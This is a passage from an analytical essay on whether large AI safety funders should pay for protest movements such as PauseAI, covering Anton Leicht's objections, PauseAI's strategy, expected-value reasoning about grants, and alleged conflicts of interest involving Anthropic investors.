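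A demand that is reasonable at first may also become an embarrassment. Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), gave the example of a movement built around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on training computation. Either demand would have been unworkable by the time he wrote, because companies had gone far past GPT-4 and found ways to improve models besides larger training runs. Politicians who remember the old demand may take the next one less seriously.

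Campaigns that name a threshold, as the 2023 open letter did, run a real risk that it will become outdated. The risk is less serious for Stop the AI Race, whose conditional promise applies to whatever the frontier is at the time, and for a treaty that lets technical bodies revise its limits. Campaigners can therefore avoid this problem fairly easily, but they still face the more basic question of whether slowing down is a good idea.

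### Steering and recalling a movement

Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, has made the most detailed case against building a popular movement for AI safety. He addressed his advice to large funders, though he isn't one himself. He thought they should dissociate themselves very clearly from movement-building to avoid damaging their more effective projects.

Leicht argued that people join a movement by committing to some loose ideas and a few specific demands, and then judge it by whether it wins those demands. When new research changes which policies make sense, a think tank can publish a new paper, but a movement's leaders have to persuade thousands of people to want something else, and many members will see the change as a betrayal. He pointed to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. After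 the campaign won the referendum, its supporters were hard to redirect to another cause, and the UK Independence Party did poorly in the following years.

In his view, road safety campaigners can change tactics more easily because they can count deaths. If the figures show that seatbelt laws have done what they can, campaigners can move on to car design or speed limits. Nobody can observe a fall in the probability of human extinction. A campaign might even make matters worse while appearing to succeed, if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models to the public but kept using them internally, where outsiders can't see them.

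Leicht expected a protest movement to take up more popular causes. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI have not drawn large crowds, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. Organizers would therefore have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general, who might reasonably want the movement to work on those concerns. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

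A funder who regrets backing a think tank can decline to renew the grant, and the work usually shrinks. Ending a grant to a movement does less to undo its effects, because the members will still be in contact and will still associate the cause with whatever message the grant helped to spread. Coefficient Giving prefers to start with one or two years of funding and renew after seeing results, but this works much less well when the results can outlive the funding.

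Parts of this argument are weaker than they appear. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no overarching goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, and that measures such as transparency rules were too small to rally people. But an international halt to frontier development is among the most ambitious policy goals, and it is easy to explain. He also described the push to build a movement as well-funded, which is hard to reconcile with PauseAI Global's total funding of under $600,000 since 2023.

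A large funder also can't prevent a movement by refusing to pay for it. Opposition to data centers, for example, grew with very little institutional money. The funder decides only whether the part of the movement concerned with catastrophic risk has staff, training and some influence over the rest. If public anger about AI is going to grow anyway, withholding money may make the movement even less likely to focus on that risk.

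Leicht preferred small organizations that each speak for a particular group on a particular issue. His model was Encode, a youth organization that worked on legislation on child sexual abuse material. Artists could organize around copyright and workers around employment. He thought such groups would be harder for other causes to take over, and that their mistakes would do less damage to organizations known for AI safety. In an interview with Transformer, he conceded that there was a huge gap in understanding between people who consider themselves insiders and everyone else, and he had no solution to it.

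### Names, access and concentrated money

The Midas Project, a small group that campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies, has given a rare account of what funders tell applicants privately. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, it said that most of its money had come from individual donors. It also said it had heard that some institutional funders found its work hard to support because its adversarial approach carried too much risk, particularly reputational and legal risk.

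A donor with many grantees has to consider how funding a campaign could affect the others. If the campaign accuses a company of breaking its safety promises, the company may sue, and reporters may ask who paid for the accusation. The same donor may also fund researchers who need the company's cooperation to test its models, or lobbyists who need to meet an official friendly to the company, and they may then find it harder to get access.

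The Midas Project's account is secondhand and names no funder. The group had other weaknesses as an applicant. It had operated for a few months on about $25,000 and admitted that it lacked a strong record on its main goals. When one campaign asked an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities, the company only released an acceptable use policy. The group did expect a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an adversarial approach had not put off every institution.

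Muehlhauser has also said that AI companies are creating enormous risks to humanity and that specific reckless behavior deserves criticism. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticized the companies in official communications, and he thought such criticism was too rare. However, a policy group can have a lawyer check a harsh assessment before publishing it, whereas nobody can check the signs at a march this way.

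Protest organizers also have little control over who joins. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer described reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord chat over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. A hostile politician could still link the group and its funders to the attack, even though the messages are not evidence that the group encouraged him.

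Professional organizations face this problem too. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center could cut ties by ending his employment, which an open protest network can't do with someone who once posted in its chat.

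A campaign may also lose credibility because of who funds it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thought this happened partly because politicians believed the popular opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had been setting up groups on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have traced the opposition to those groups and dismissed it as astroturfing, a campaign funded and directed from above but presented as spontaneous. He added that senior administration officials were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could link to its major funders.

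This is an argument against large funders paying for a movement, but a movement could still be useful. If politicians discount support that a billionaire has paid for, PauseAI may be more persuasive with a thousand small donors than with one large grant. But PauseAI US depended on one large gift in late 2024, so it was not in a good position to claim that small donors funded it.

The same risk applies to specialist policy work. In a comment on the financial troubles of a Washington AI policy group, someone in government relations wrote that opponents had tied AI safety advocates to their funders, which increased the risk to prominent donors who supported federal policy work. The commenter suggested that small donations might help offset this. Donors can also do damage. Leicht himself noted that the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who had been a major donor to effective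 altruist causes, had badly hurt AI safety's reputation.

By July 2026, Leicht was worried mainly about professional political spending. In *The Flood*, he expected many AI company employees to become very rich as their employers went public, and to spend some of the money on AI policy. Only a few established advocacy groups and super PACs existed to receive it. If the money flowed "too narrowly and visibly", he warned, it would motivate opponents, raise suspicion and perhaps make politicians avoid AI altogether. High-profile spending by the industry had already led some candidates to stop commenting on AI.

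Leicht illustrated the problem with a draft bill of nearly 300 pages, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and, in exchange, overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the trade, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He was more concerned that other politicians would learn to keep unfamiliar ideas about AI safety to themselves.

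He wanted donors to spread their money across more organizations with different tactics and political allies, not to give less. His warning therefore applies more strongly to the $48 million that safety groups and donors put into elections than to the $200,000 the Future of Life Institute recommended for PauseAI US. A funder who accepted his warning would have reason to worry about depending on a few respected Washington groups, which is roughly the result of supporting only specialists.

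### Putting numbers on possible harm

The 2020 account uses a simple calculation to show how possible harm reduces a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value, the average result over many such grants, is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

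A campaign could raise or lower the odds that a good AI law passes. Suppose a grant has a 10 percent chance of raising those odds by 2 percentage points, because organizers win over a wavering legislator. It also has a 5 percent chance of lowering them by 3 points, because the campaign drives away a legislator whom specialists had nearly persuaded. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected gain is 0.10 × 2, or 0.20 points, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.05 points.

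If the chance of harm is 8 percent instead, the expected loss rises to 0.24 points and the grant does more harm than good.

| Chance of harm | Expected gain (points) | Expected loss (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The result turns negative when the chance of harm rises above about 6.7 percent. These inputs are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones for an AI campaign. No grantmaker could reliably tell a 5 percent risk from an 8 percent one, so two careful people could read the same application and disagree about whether it would help at all.

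The result depends just as much on the possible benefit. If a successful campaign would raise the odds of a good law by 4 points rather than 2, the expected gain doubles to 0.40 points, and the grant would do net damage only if the chance of harm exceeded 13 percent. A campaigner who expects more from success can therefore accept a funder's estimate of the risk and still want the grant. The funder should also count only the effects that the grant adds. If a protest group would hold the same march without the money, the funder should leave that march's harms and benefits out of the calculation.

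A grant with a positive expected value may still lose to another grant. If the campaign grant costs $200,000 and gains 0.05 percentage points, the funder pays $4 million per point. If a policy group could gain 0.10 points with the same money, the funder would pay $2 million per point. Open Philanthropy set a minimum for how much good each dollar should do and said that uncertainty about harm was often enough to keep a goal from becoming a priority. It had not yet settled the minimum for AI.

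The comparison is fair only if the funder applies the same test to specialists. Lobbyists can support the wrong bill, and an advertisement against a sympathetic legislator can lose an ally just as a protest can. The 2014 book *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, helped bring the danger of advanced AI to public attention, and according to Transformer it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The readers who started that company were wealthy technologists, the kind of people specialists usually try to persuade.

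A funder may also reject a campaign without making any such calculation. Muehlhauser has said that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund something were wrong. Very often, he wrote, the staff thought the work was good or important but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter.

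## The campaigners' case for an organized public

PauseAI Global's leaders agree with Muehlhauser that the main thing missing is political will. They made their fullest case for building it in a June 2026 appeal, where they also announced how little money they had left. They argue that even if an expert persuades a politician that AI is dangerous, the politician will do nothing unless voters are asking for action.

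In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes (2026) asked readers to imagine an expert from ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament (MEP) an excellent briefing. By the end, she more or less believes that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. But acting on this would mean spending political capital, fighting an industry her own government is courting for investment, and moving before colleagues who would rather wait to see who ends up looking foolish. None of her constituents has written to her about AI, so she returns to the subjects they do write about.

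Now suppose that in the six months before the meeting, many constituents had told her that they cared about AI risk and would consider it when voting in the next election. The expert gives the same briefing, but this time she has the political support to act on it. A better briefing would have made no difference, because the first one had already convinced her.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, thinks that a fear of standing alone also keeps professionals quiet. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls usually keeps his clients, but one who loses money on an unusual bet has nobody to share the blame with. Politicians who speak up about AI early take a similar risk, which shrinks once enough respectable people have spoken.

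The story is based on a remark by the MEP Saskia Bricmont at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes gave two versions of what seems to be the same conversation. In one, an unnamed MEP agreed with them but could not act without public support. In the other, they named Bricmont and wrote that she agreed but asked for more public support. The second version is weaker, since politicians often ask activists for more support, and some use the lack of it as a polite excuse. PauseAI is the only source for the remark.

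A volunteer in Australia had a similar experience when a politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, although surveys were finding that about four fifths of people worried about its downsides. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, wrote a single letter and was offered a meeting in response. These stories suggest that the first few constituents to write can make a difference, but they don't show how many it would take to change a vote.

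### What a treaty would need

PauseAI wants a global moratorium on training the most capable AI systems, with a way to verify compliance and a permanent body to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes think this requires five conditions:

1. A public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Enough agreement among experts and officials that a pause is the responsible position.
3. Enough political will in several major powers that staying out is unattractive.
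4. A technical and legal framework that governments can put into effect.
5. The ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

PauseAI says it helps build a public mandate, political will in major powers and the ability to respond to a crisis. It leaves expert agreement and the technical framework mostly to scientists and policy organizations.

PauseAI Global's claim about the major powers is the hardest to support. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, but PauseAI Global had no organized presence in Asia when it wrote the appeal, and the American group is a separate organization. One reader who liked the strategy gave this as his main reason for not donating. He guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers started it, but admitted he had no evidence for the number.

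Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. One thought countries outside either camp, such as Indonesia or Singapore, could propose terms that neither power would regard as surrender. Another had raised his estimate of the chance of a pause treaty from about 15 percent, but it was still far below 50 percent.

### Roles in a movement and signals to politicians

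PauseAI uses a framework by Bill Moyer, an American social movement strategist, to describe its place in AI safety. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs four roles filled at the same time, and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

| Role | Work | PauseAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal | The concerned public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
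| Change agent | Organizes citizens through local groups and coalitions | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs officials and drafts policy from inside institutions | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the public agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anger at AI |

If Moyer is right, large funders have paid for reformers and experts while leaving the change agent's work almost undone. But the framework doesn't show how much money each role needs, and da Rui and Fournes called it a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law. Organizations also mix the roles. PauseAI's German chapter, for example, has done a reformer's job by briefing more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

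Da Rui and Fournes do not see PauseAI as a rebel, although many people would because it holds protests. Their reason is that they use marches to show politicians how many people care and how serious they are. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who proposed that political leaders respond to four signals from a movement: worthiness (the participants seem respectable and credible), unity (they ask for the same thing), numbers (there are many of them), and commitment (they are willing to keep going or bear some cost).

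PauseAI expects experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person to supply most of the worthiness, so letters and emails from other supporters can be clumsy, since they are meant to show numbers and commitment. However, PauseAI's Activoice tool lets a supporter send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute, which makes large numbers easier to reach but each email weaker evidence of commitment. A politician who knows how the tool works may reasonably give more weight to ten people who come to a local office than to many such emails.

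### Building before the crisis

Campaigners expect the chance for a treaty to come suddenly, after an accident or a public warning. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe brief surges when many people beyond a cause's usual members join it. During such a surge, politicians may consider measures they would normally dismiss. A group can use the surge only if it already has trained organizers, local chapters and a clear demand, because it can't create these in a week.

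Some research supports this. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed in the cause. The main differences were that those who went had more ties to other participants and more organizing experience than those who withdrew. Damon Centola, who studies how behavior spreads, found that people usually need repeated contact with several people they trust before they take a risky public position. An advertising campaign launched after a disaster would not give them that contact.

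PauseAI therefore wants organizers to train other organizers, as Ella Baker did in the civil rights movement. The research is a good reason to start early, but it only covers who joins a movement, and a movement that recruits well can still fail to change a law.

PauseAI had a chance to try the plan in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fournes told people in AI safety to drop everything for the next few days and contact journalists and legislators, attend protests and speak out publicly. He asked them to call for a pause treaty between the United States and China, and for a British summit to arrange one. PauseAI had chapters ready to receive volunteers, as its plan required, but it was short of capacity and asked for help.

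In those days, Fournes most wanted AI safety professionals to do policy and media outreach. He said that cold emails offering to brief politicians and journalists worked surprisingly often. A funder of specialist policy work could take this as evidence that a crisis also increases demand for briefers.

Campaigners may also declare too many decisive moments. In its newsletter article *Into the endgame*, PauseAI expected people to remember the summer of 2026 as the time when everything changed. Volunteers can drop everything once or twice, but a movement is hard to sustain if campaigners always describe the next few days as the most important.

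### Asking for a pause to get moderate rules

Holly Elmore has argued since 2023 that demanding a pause is useful even if no government agrees to one. Her argument depends on the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable. If legislators hear a serious demand to stop frontier development, licensing or mandatory testing may seem like a moderate compromise. If they hear only about licensing, then licensing becomes the extreme position, and the industry can bargain it down.

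She also thinks that the demand for a pause shifts the burden of proof to the companies, which have to explain why anyone should let them continue, whereas in a debate about particular rules, advocates must show that AI is dangerous enough to justify each one. Outside pressure could also help specialists, because a company worried about public anger might welcome outside testers it would otherwise keep away.

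Elmore's main example is animal advocacy. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies, but it also holds protests, and more radical activists break into farms to film conditions. A company may agree to the Humane League's terms because the alternatives look worse. A commenter on *Pausing AI might be good policy but it's bad politics* gave a similar example from climate politics. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, which the commenter thought helped bring the 2050 target into the mainstream.

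These comparisons show that radical demands and moderate reforms can coexist, but not that the demands caused the reforms. Climate scientists' warnings could have produced both the protests and the 2050 target. Campaigners also don't always present a pause as radical. Elmore called PauseAI US's position "moderate but firm" when she asked for donations. If the public already considers a pause moderate, demanding one can't do much to make licensing look moderate by comparison, though Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban might do more.

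Three years after she began, Elmore published *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), which lists changes that AI safety experts in Berkeley had told her were close to impossible. Americans were ranking the danger of AI above abortion and guns, she wrote, and the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney had called the risk of extinction the country's most urgent priority. The White House had just used export controls to shut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model, and she considered this a partial pause. She argued that people forget how quickly opinion can move, as many have forgotten that they once opposed gay marriage.

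This is good evidence that the subject is not too strange for mainstream politics, but much weaker evidence that pause campaigns caused the change. AI systems became far more capable during those three years, and politicians could have become worried by watching them.

### A broader base

Elmore and PauseAI want the public to support a demand about catastrophic risk. Other campaigners would start with whatever already makes people angry about AI. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence on its own. He said it would need allies among groups already feeling AI's effects, such as workers and parents. He thought these people would fight hardest, and that Congress would write AI laws for whichever organized groups turned up.

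John Sherman, who now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, worries mainly about extinction, but he recommends taking "side roads" to the subject through jobs, children and data centers. He also wants ordinary people to raise it in their own communities, because listeners may distrust experts who arrive from elsewhere.

Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of a program for AI safety video creators, complained that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work. If funders won't pay for a broad movement without evidence, and nobody has built one to study, the evidence can never appear. A funder could get that evidence by paying for a trial in a few districts and comparing them with similar districts that received nothing.

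Transformer's article urges AI safety advocates to give up some control of their message, while PauseAI has designed its whole structure to keep that control. A coalition about jobs and data centers could attract many more people, but it might neglect the risk of extinction, as Leicht fears. PauseAI's narrower demand avoids this problem but attracts fewer people.

Even people who already agree have been hard to mobilize. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) reports that, at last check, a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join MIRI's march on Washington, which requires 100,000. It says that more people than that surely work in AI safety, and that until recently PauseAI was the only major group in the field known to have tried activism or coalition-building. The number may be low because there had been so little organizing, or because few people in the field want to march.

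### PauseAI's replies to four objections

Many skeptics believe that public opinion has little influence on decisions about frontier AI. A reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, pointed to the restriction on Claude Fable, which the White House imposed without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency. But he maintained that governments won't agree to a lasting international pause without one, because a pause would constrain both a powerful industry and their own ambitions. He added that if no voters defend a policy one president adopted overnight, another can reverse it just as quickly.

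The narrower claim is reasonable, but it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing. If they are right, the history of those moratoria offers campaigners little direct support.

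PauseAI has better evidence against the objection that nobody could build a movement in time. Its British chapter got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Eight MEPs attended the Brussels conference. According to da Rui and Fournes, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested afterwards that development be restricted beyond certain capability levels. A training event the same month drew about 80 people from 15 countries, and some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. The French chapter had started ten local groups since December. In the first network-wide campaign, twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

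That is a lot of activity for a small budget, though it does not include passing a law. It also supports the funding request less directly than it seems to, because much of the money would pay for central staff. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that volunteers and chapters had planned most of the visible work before the new executive team took over, and that nobody could yet trace what the new structure had added. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He has a strong interest in that forecast, although he also worked unpaid for two years because he believed the same thing.

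The CeSIA reader thought PauseAI was worth funding but also worried that people might agree with its ideas without wanting to be associated with it, because the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed the difference to PauseAI's smaller reach rather than a worse reputation, noting that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024. He admitted that scientists such as Bengio kept some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. If the most respected experts do this, PauseAI will find it harder to show what Tilly called worthiness.

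Another common objection is that a mass movement would drift from its purpose, polarize the issue or become hostile to AI in general. PauseAI replies that it has designed its organization to prevent this, and the CeSIA reader added that some public movement on AI is coming anyway. Growing opposition to data centers supports that prediction, but PauseAI's ability to steer such a movement is mostly untested.

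One piece of PauseAI's evidence seems to be wrong. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the assembly after the London march, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee disputed this, saying that participants sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and that he saw no sign that anyone changed their mind. The organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. He also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned existential risk.

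PauseAI replies to the charge that a pause is unachievable by arguing that an organized public would be useful anyway, because the same people could support red lines (limits that developers must never cross), an international agency or better verification. Fournes called the pause an instrument and the organized public the real product. Da Rui and Fournes also argued that the belief that nobody can stop the race helps keep it going. As evidence that China might cooperate, they noted that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that in 2025 a Chinese government framework added loss of control to the risks it tracks. This shows that some influential people in China are worried, but not that the government would sign a treaty.

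The idea that the constituency could support other measures is harder to reconcile with PauseAI's need for a single demand. Fournes said a precise demand holds the movement together and makes it harder for politicians to capture. Da Rui and Fournes also said they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but Leicht warned that movements are hard to redirect.

### Safeguards and their limits

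PauseAI Global is a federation of chapters that largely run their own work. Under its charter, each chapter adopts the same mission statement, values, public positions and code of conduct, and may add to but not contradict them. The global organization licenses the PauseAI name to chapters and can revoke the license. It was also taking control of their web domains and social media accounts, but had not finished by June. Local groups pass important press requests up to the national or global level.

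The rule of nonviolence is stricter. PauseAI says it will publicly disown and refuse to ally with anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes thought the movement could recover from an association with violence if it acted quickly, but that the damage would otherwise be catastrophic.

PauseAI can revoke a chapter's license to use its name, but the chapter's members will keep their contacts and opinions. According to a director of PauseAI Australia, about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He said there was a real danger of becoming a general anti-AI group, and that the chapter deals with it by keeping its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. This may work while the leaders do most of the talking, but it will be harder if the chapter grows as PauseAI hopes.

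Others worry that outsiders could take over the political support a movement builds. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, one reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* passed on an argument from a private group chat. The argument was that inexperienced activists gather political support and more skilled operators then take it over. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator meant to restrain the railroads, which the railroads may later have used to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a sham safety body that approves their own research and forbids everyone else's.

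PauseAI answered that it would guard against this with a precise demand, well-drafted policy and members trained to recognize industry tactics. Another reader made the stronger argument that the example involves a captured regulator, so it counts against any attempt at regulation, including quiet lobbying. The person who had relayed the original argument thought support built in private might be somewhat easier to protect. Both sides relied only on historical analogies.

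None of PauseAI Global's safeguards cover PauseAI US, and the appeal said little about the American group except that it had different leaders and a different approach. Several readers objected. One argued that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without knowing how the two organizations had developed together, and asked for more candor from a group seeking donations. Another thought that as long as the two shared a name, the public would judge each by the other's actions, whatever their legal status.

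Part of the dispute was about Elmore's social media posts. The reader who had asked for more candor accused her of vicious personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and said he would give nothing to either organization as things stood. Another reader found much of her writing appealing and thought she was probably doing more good than harm. A PauseAI US employee defended telling people it is wrong to work for AI companies, and said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. PauseAI Global promised a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US once Fournes returned from leave.

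## Whether donors' interests and legal limits explain the gap

Campaigners often suspect that funders have undisclosed reasons beyond their stated worries about evidence and backfire. Some point to the donors' investments in AI companies. Others blame Good Ventures' preferences, or grantmakers who come from research and are most comfortable funding research. American tax law could also be a factor, and Open Philanthropy cited it in at least one rejection letter.

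### Stakes in AI companies

Holly Elmore made the bluntest accusation in late 2025, when she wrote that Open Philanthropy "gave me the runaround bc they want Anthropic to win". She alleged that its staff gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that they lied to her because they served Anthropic's interests. She offered no evidence of this motive. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a judgment that a group fell just short.

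The accusation is based on real financial and personal ties. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first major funding round, and Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind, now part of Google. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, advised Moskovitz to make the Anthropic investment. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board between 2017 and 2021 and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

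Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI, though he does not plan to say how much. He objected to people inferring his opinion on a specific issue from his marriage, but said he had not meant to dismiss the conflict of interest or to claim that it wasn't affecting his views.

Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he worked at Open Philanthropy. When he left the board in 2024, Anthropic announced that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and he explained that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. This puzzled some observers, who had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded little applied policy work and that Anthropic also supported most of what it did fund, such as better methods for testing models. Elmore dates her refusal to 2023, the year before he left.

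Coefficient Giving may soon have another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favorite of Anthropic executives. It is likely to be one of the two main vehicles for charitable money from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. An adviser hoping to work with those donors might avoid offending them even if no one at Anthropic asked it to. Still, Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that you don't necessarily want companies regulating themselves.

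Coefficient Giving also funds some of the journalism about this dispute. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder. Transformer has reported on the protests in detail and published an argument for a broader movement, so this funding has evidently not prevented the outlet from publishing such views.

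In an online exchange with a critic, Tallinn defended his investments, describing his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed similar policies. He thought Anthropic would have raised the same money without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He also gives more as his net worth rises, and he considers his giving more necessary if AI advances quickly, which is when AI investments would pay best.

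The critic replied that an investor appears to endorse a company and may then find it socially harder to criticize the company. Tallinn agreed that he had hesitated over signaling approval, and he had discussed it with two MIRI leaders at the time. He still didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. That is a reasonable defense of the investment, but it doesn't show whether owning part of Anthropic affects which grants appeal to him.

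Tallinn's fund offers some protection against this. Its outside evaluators change regularly, and according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they may support work outside the funders' priorities.

The grants are better evidence than anyone's account of the donors' motives. Elmore named Tallinn's fund among the backers of PauseAI US in the same reply in which she accused Open Philanthropy. Then, in its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, assuming the amounts are in the same order as the donors' names. The total is about two and a half times what PauseAI Global had spent since 2023, and would cover about five years of the budget it said it needed to survive.

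Two of Anthropic's first investors are funding a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next frontier model. This is strong evidence against the simplest conflict-of-interest explanation, that people who own shares in AI companies refuse to fund anyone trying to halt those companies.

A weaker version of this explanation could still be true. Donors might support a campaign only as long as it stays small, or personal ties might affect an adviser's staff more than the donors. Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which was written from inside the organization. Moskovitz's $480,000 is about 0.05% of that. But according to the same article, Coefficient Giving also wants to see technology built for verifying agreements. A pause treaty would need that technology, so funding it would be odd if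 the only aim were for Anthropic to win.

### What Good Ventures will pay for

Moskovitz and Tuna could also shape the field through their ordinary preferences, without considering their investments. In late 2024 Muehlhauser published a post clarifying Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The discussion that followed is the most detailed public account of how Good Ventures' limits affect Open Philanthropy, its adviser.

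Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they might shift. His team recommended such projects to other donors instead. He said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work, but that after years of searching the team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend.

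One critic answered that Good Ventures used to approve nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so applicants could take a refusal as the staff's opinion of their work. They could no longer assume this once Good Ventures began declining whole areas, and the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. Muehlhauser accepted this last point, but said that the groups his team recommended often got funded in the end.

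They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and cited a project to which other donors would contribute about $20 million a year. The critic credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, $10 million, and compared it with the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on its advice. Counting projects this way, other donors would need about three of them, or $30 million a year, to reach 5 percent.

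That calculation covers everything Open Philanthropy worked on, most of which wasn't AI. The critic conceded that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower in AI governance, the area where a protest group would probably apply for funding. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a campaign is to find another donor through Open Philanthropy.

The critic's other argument, which is more relevant to protest, is that an adviser who keeps recommending grants its main donor dislikes will damage the relationship. Its staff therefore have a reason to agree with the donor, especially on grants that affect the donor's reputation, and may judge those grants less accurately. They might not notice, because such projects would just seem less promising to them. Muehlhauser replied that his colleagues disagreed a lot about which grants were good enough, and that Good Ventures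 was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders they advised.

Neither of them mentioned a rule against protest groups. Good Ventures could have been similarly reluctant to fund protest, which also puts a donor's reputation at risk, but this is a guess by analogy. The 2026 round makes it less likely that Moskovitz himself objects to funding protest. He also gave to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $785,000 from him. Through that fund, he seems willing to support some kinds of work that Good Ventures has been reluctant to pay for on its adviser's recommendation.

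### Who reads the applications

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws from 2023 until its money ran out in 2025. It drafted a licensing system with independent audits for advanced AI, and its staff had 406 meetings with congressional aides. Three offices accepted edits that CAIP thought made their draft bills safer, including one that widened the powers of a safety office. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, later published the rejections he had received from the main AI safety funders.

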